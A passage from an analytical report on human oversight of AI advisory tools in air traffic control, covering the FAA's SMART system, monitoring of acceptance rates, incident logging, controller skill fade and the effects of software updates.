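On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for traffic around three Washington-area airports. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. It then recommends changes to routes and schedules. According to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, it is a planning layer alongside existing systems, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

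Because SMART works hours or days ahead, the people who judge its advice should have far more time than a controller with 58 seconds to turn an aircraft. A poor recommendation will usually cause delay rather than danger, but it could affect safety indirectly, for example by sending a dozen extra flights into an understaffed sector.

Reports differ on who decides whether to act on SMART's recommendations. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* (Pope, 2026) says that specialists at a centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that controllers can heed or ignore the advice. The difference matters because a manager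 who accepts a reroute does not have to handle the resulting traffic.

Several reviews are not necessarily safer than one. If three groups each independently caught 80% of unsound recommendations, fewer than one in 100 would get past all of them. But if the first group caught 80% and the other two caught only 20% each because they assumed someone had already checked, about 13 in 100 would get through.

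On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART and explain how it had tested the system. According to Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*, they asked whether the FAA had completed a signed safety risk document, how it had validated the models' accuracy, and how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data. They also asked whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it. The FAA told a newspaper that it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the programme.

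One of the signatories, Representative Don Beyer, had said a week earlier that a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Other critics object more broadly that SMART will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

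Six days before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Eight weeks later, on 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of the country's en route centres. If the planned 90-day evaluation began at the launch, this was day 50. The announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

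According to the FAA, SMART had by then contributed to 180 reroutes, which on average shortened a flight by 10 minutes and saved almost 80 gallons of fuel. That is between three and four reroutes a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The FAA gave The Dallas Morning News one example, a shorter route for a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth, but did not identify the flight. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) repeats the story.

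These results are encouraging, but they describe only recommendations that people accepted. The following are not public:

- how many recommendations SMART made, and how many each group of reviewers rejected;
- why they rejected them, and whether they were right to;
- how the FAA calculated the savings, and whether the reroutes delayed other flights;
- the safety evaluation, and the standard SMART had to meet before the FAA expanded it;
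- what training the local managers had, and what criteria they use to accept or reject advice;
- what controllers think of the recommendations they have had to work with.

SMART may be working well, but nobody outside the FAA can tell from the count of 180 accepted recommendations alone. If SMART made 190 recommendations, its users accepted nearly all of them, but if it made 1,800, they rejected 90%, which would call for very different follow-up.

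The records for rail and shipping are no fuller. The closest case is the automatic route setting used by the 21 British signallers described earlier, but that system sets routes itself, so there are no acceptances or rejections to count.

### Four things to monitor

For the heading adviser, a control centre would need at least the information below.

| What to monitor | Example | What it can reveal |
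|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by type of case | 89% in clear weather, 62% in storms | A change that the overall rate hides |
| Reasons for rejection | "Other traffic", "wrong data", "too late", "preferred another solution" | Whether to fix the software, the data or the timing |
| Input data | A new route, a new aircraft type, a radar feed that drops out | Conditions the developer never tested |
| Incidents and near misses | A recommended turn takes A within 4 miles of C | A mistake that both the system and the controller missed |

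The first row shows Operator B's percentages. If 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are storm recommendations, as before, B's overall acceptance rate is 86.5%. In a calm month with only 20 storm recommendations per 1,000, it would rise to 88.7%, even though neither B nor the adviser had changed. A manager who looked only at the overall rate might credit the developer for a rise caused by the weather.

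Reasons for rejection are useful, but if controllers have to fill in a box only when they reject, accepting becomes the easier choice, which can distort the results. The centre should ask about a random sample of both acceptances and rejections. It should ask soon after each decision, because the pilots in the false fire warning trials remembered evidence that had never been there.

Changes in input data can make a system's advice unsound even when the software has no fault. The more sources a system uses, the more often at least one of them will be wrong. If each of SMART's 200 streams were correct 99.9% of the time, and they failed independently, at least one would be faulty about 18% of the time. Most such faults would be harmless, but somebody has to know which ones are harmful. A system can also encounter new conditions when its owner uses it in new places. Experience with autumn weather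 around Washington is a poor guide to winter storms in Minneapolis or Denver.

Incidents are the weakest of the four as an early warning, because they are rare and other protections may hide the mistake. If an automated system recommends an unsound turn that brings two aircraft too close, and the collision alarm sounds in time, the centre may record a successful alarm and never examine the system that recommended the turn. Staff should therefore trace every alarm back to any recommendation that preceded it.

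### When the acceptance rate goes up

If B's acceptance rate rises from 86.5% to 89.3% in the usual mix of weather, the adviser may have improved, or B may be checking less carefully. The table shows how either change could produce the same figure, again assuming that a wrong acceptance is 20 times as harmful as a wrong rejection (*r*).

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Before | Better advice, same checking | Same advice, weaker checking |
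|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations | 950 | 990 | 950 |
| Sound ones accepted | 855 | 891 | 874 |
| Unsound ones accepted | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| Acceptance rate | 86.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 30% | 7% | 29% |
| Cost per recommendation | 0.295*r* | 0.139*r* | 0.456*r* |

Better advice cuts the cost by about half, while weaker checking raises it by about half. Yet reviewing the rejections, the obvious follow-up, gives a misleading picture of both changes. When B's checking weakens, the share of justified rejections hardly moves, so everything looks normal. When the advice improves, that share falls to 7% because few unsound recommendations are left to reject, and a manager might conclude that B has become too fussy.

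Reviewers need to examine the recommendations B accepted. An expert panel could replay a random sample of 200 and judge whether each was sound, using only what B could have known at the time. On average, the sample would contain about four unsound recommendations if checking had weakened, and fewer than one if the advice had improved.

The overall acceptance rate also provides a quick check that needs no panel. An operator who accepts 90% of sound advice and 20% of unsound advice cannot accept more than 90% overall, however good the adviser becomes. If B's overall rate climbs to 94%, B's behaviour must have changed. The change may be an improvement, if B has learned to recognise sound turns that once looked odd, but its cause is worth investigating.

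Faster responses would fit either explanation. Giving operators deliberately unsound advice can show which is right, but these tests belong in a simulator, because a fake heading accepted in service would go to a real aircraft. Airport security staff, by contrast, can safely insert fake images of weapons among real X-rays, because a screener who misses one harms nobody.

Regular sampling can also catch a decline in the quality of the advice itself. In the earlier two-band example, 99% of high-confidence recommendations were sound, and the danger was that a drop to 95% would go unnoticed. If the centre reviewed 100 of these recommendations a week and raised an alarm when four or more were unsound, it would have about one false alarm a year with no decline. After a drop to 95%, it would have a 74% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance within two.

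A centre with 80,000 high-confidence recommendations a year would still receive about 62 extra unsound ones in each of those weeks. Sampling alone is therefore too slow to justify letting controllers skip their checks. An automatic check could compare the distance the adviser predicted with the distance on radar for every accepted turn. It would miss rejected turns, since nobody flew them, but it could detect a faulty wind forecast on the first day.

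### EXP-09 and the record of an exchange

In objective EXP-09, EASA asks the developer to provide a way to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain how the system behaved and interacted with the user. The data are used for routine safety monitoring, which requires a modest amount of data about every recommendation over months or years, and for investigating accidents and incidents, which requires every detail of a few minutes.

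Suppose a controller accepts the recommended turn for aircraft A, and A comes too close to aircraft C. The times below come from the earlier time budget.

| Time | What happened | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The adviser proposed the turn | The software version, the traffic data it used, its confidence level and its reasons |
| 0 s | The display highlighted B but not C | A recording of the screen, or enough data to redraw it |
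| 13 s | The controller began checking other traffic | Clicks, display settings and any other calls at the time |
| 36 s | The controller radioed the turn | The voice recording |
| 53 s | A began to turn | The radar track |

Control centres already keep radio and radar recordings, which cover the last two rows. Without the first three rows, an investigator would know that the controller sent A towards C but not that the display had left C out, and would naturally conclude that the controller was careless.

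All of these recordings need to use the same clock. If the radio recording's clock were 10 seconds behind the display log's, the controller would appear to have radioed the turn after 26 seconds and spent 10 seconds checking the traffic instead of 20. The developer also has to keep old versions of the software, because running this year's version on last year's traffic may give a different answer.

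Rejections are harder to record than acceptances because a controller can reject a recommended heading by giving another instruction, without touching the adviser. The log therefore has to link each recommendation to what the controller did next, and to distinguish a deliberate rejection from a recommendation the controller never saw. For SMART, the equivalent record would have to show who reviewed each recommendation at every stage, which is what the lawmakers were seeking when they asked how the FAA records decisions.

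Even a complete log cannot show what the controller was thinking. Eye tracking would give more evidence, but controllers might reasonably object to a camera on their eyes all day, particularly if managers could use the recordings for discipline. A centre that wants honest data should restrict who can see individual records and how they can be used.

### Do operators lose the skills they need to refuse?

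Rejecting a turn does little good unless the controller can find another solution. In the time budget, a controller who rejected the turn had 112 seconds before aircraft A had to start descending, and everything except choosing the alternative took 50 seconds, which left 62 seconds to find and check one. A practised controller who needs 25 seconds has plenty of time, but one who has followed recommendations for years and now needs 70 seconds would finish 8 seconds too late.

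The best-known evidence comes from pilots. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. This is worrying for controllers, whose work consists almost entirely of such thinking. But the experiment tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it could not directly measure how much skill anyone had lost.

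Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' performance before and after four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI to help detect precancerous growths. In procedures without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards, a decline that appeared within months. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the fall. The study also measured a detection task, and there is no comparable measurement for air traffic controllers who receive recommended turns.

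Together, these findings are moderate evidence that skills fade and weak evidence of how quickly they would fade in a control room. They are enough to justify regular practice, which is a small burden compared with finding out that operators' skills have faded only when the adviser fails.

In the UK, controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic. The rule ensures recent experience, but it was written when controllers solved traffic conflicts themselves. A controller who accepted the automated adviser's solution to every conflict could complete all 14 hours without devising any solutions. Hours on duty would then be a poor measure of practice, so a second rule is needed that counts the conflicts a controller solves without help.

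Practice in live traffic has a drawback. If the centre switches the adviser off only when traffic is light, controllers practise the easy cases, and if it does so in heavy traffic, it gives up the protection when it may be most useful. One compromise is to hide the recommendation until the controller has entered a solution, or until time is running short. The controller still has to think, and the adviser can still point out a mistake. Heavy traffic without any adviser belongs in the simulator. A requirement could read:

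> Each month, every controller shall resolve at least 20 conflicts before seeing a recommendation. Twice a year, in a simulation of peak traffic with the adviser switched off, controllers shall find and check a safe solution within 62 seconds in at least 95% of conflicts.

Refresher training should also cover known failures. One controller may see too few to learn from, but the centre's records include those seen by all its controllers, and an instructor can turn the most useful examples into exercises. The British controllers described earlier already swap tips about such failures within their watches, but controllers on other watches may not hear them.

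As well as last year's mistakes, this training should include some failures that have not happened yet but are possible according to the hazard analysis. Controllers who have practised with ten missing radar tracks will look for another and may overlook a wrongly predicted climb.

### When an update makes experience misleading

Operators learn where a system is weak, and a software update can change where those weaknesses are. In the earlier weather example, a controller who knew the adviser well accepted its advice in clear weather and rejected it in storms, without checking any of it. Now the developer retrains the model on more storm data, which makes its advice far better in storms but slightly worse in clear weather.

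| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sound in clear weather | 890 of 900 (98.9%) | 873 of 900 (97%) |
| Sound in storms | 60 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Sound overall | 95% | 97% |
| Cost if the controller accepts in clear weather and rejects in storms | 0.26*r* | 0.637*r* |
| Cost if the controller checks everything as B does | 0.295*r* | 0.217*r* |

The update made the adviser more reliable, but the controller who relied on experience now causes more than twice as much harm. Most of the increase comes from accepting 17 more unsound turns in clear weather, and the rest from rejecting 37 more sound ones in storms. Operator B, who never learned how the adviser tends to behave and checks every recommendation, benefits from the update.

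In experiments with online participants, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of an AI system could make people's decisions worse if it introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the system (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019). They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

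For the heading adviser, compatibility would be at most 98.2%, because at least 17 of the 950 recommendations that used to be sound no longer are. New errors can be serious even when the overall figure is this high, so a provider should calculate compatibility separately for each type of case and consider how bad the new errors are. It should also look for improvements, since controllers who don't know that storm advice is now sound will keep rejecting it.

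EASA's proposed ban on systems that keep learning in operation helps by making each change a distinct event that a provider can test and announce. The provider needs to announce where performance improved and where it got worse, such as "Better in storms, slightly worse in clear weather", so that the controller in the example knows to check clear-weather advice more carefully. "Version 4.2 improves overall performance" would encourage the controller to trust that advice more.

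A requirement for updates could read:

> Before installing an update, the service provider shall run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic and compare the share of sound recommendations for each type of case. If a share falls by more than one percentage point, or crosses 95.2% in either direction, the provider shall tell controllers which cases have changed and retest their knowledge of the system before they use the new version. For the first month, an expert panel shall review a daily sample of accepted recommendations, and the provider shall be able to restore the old version within one shift.
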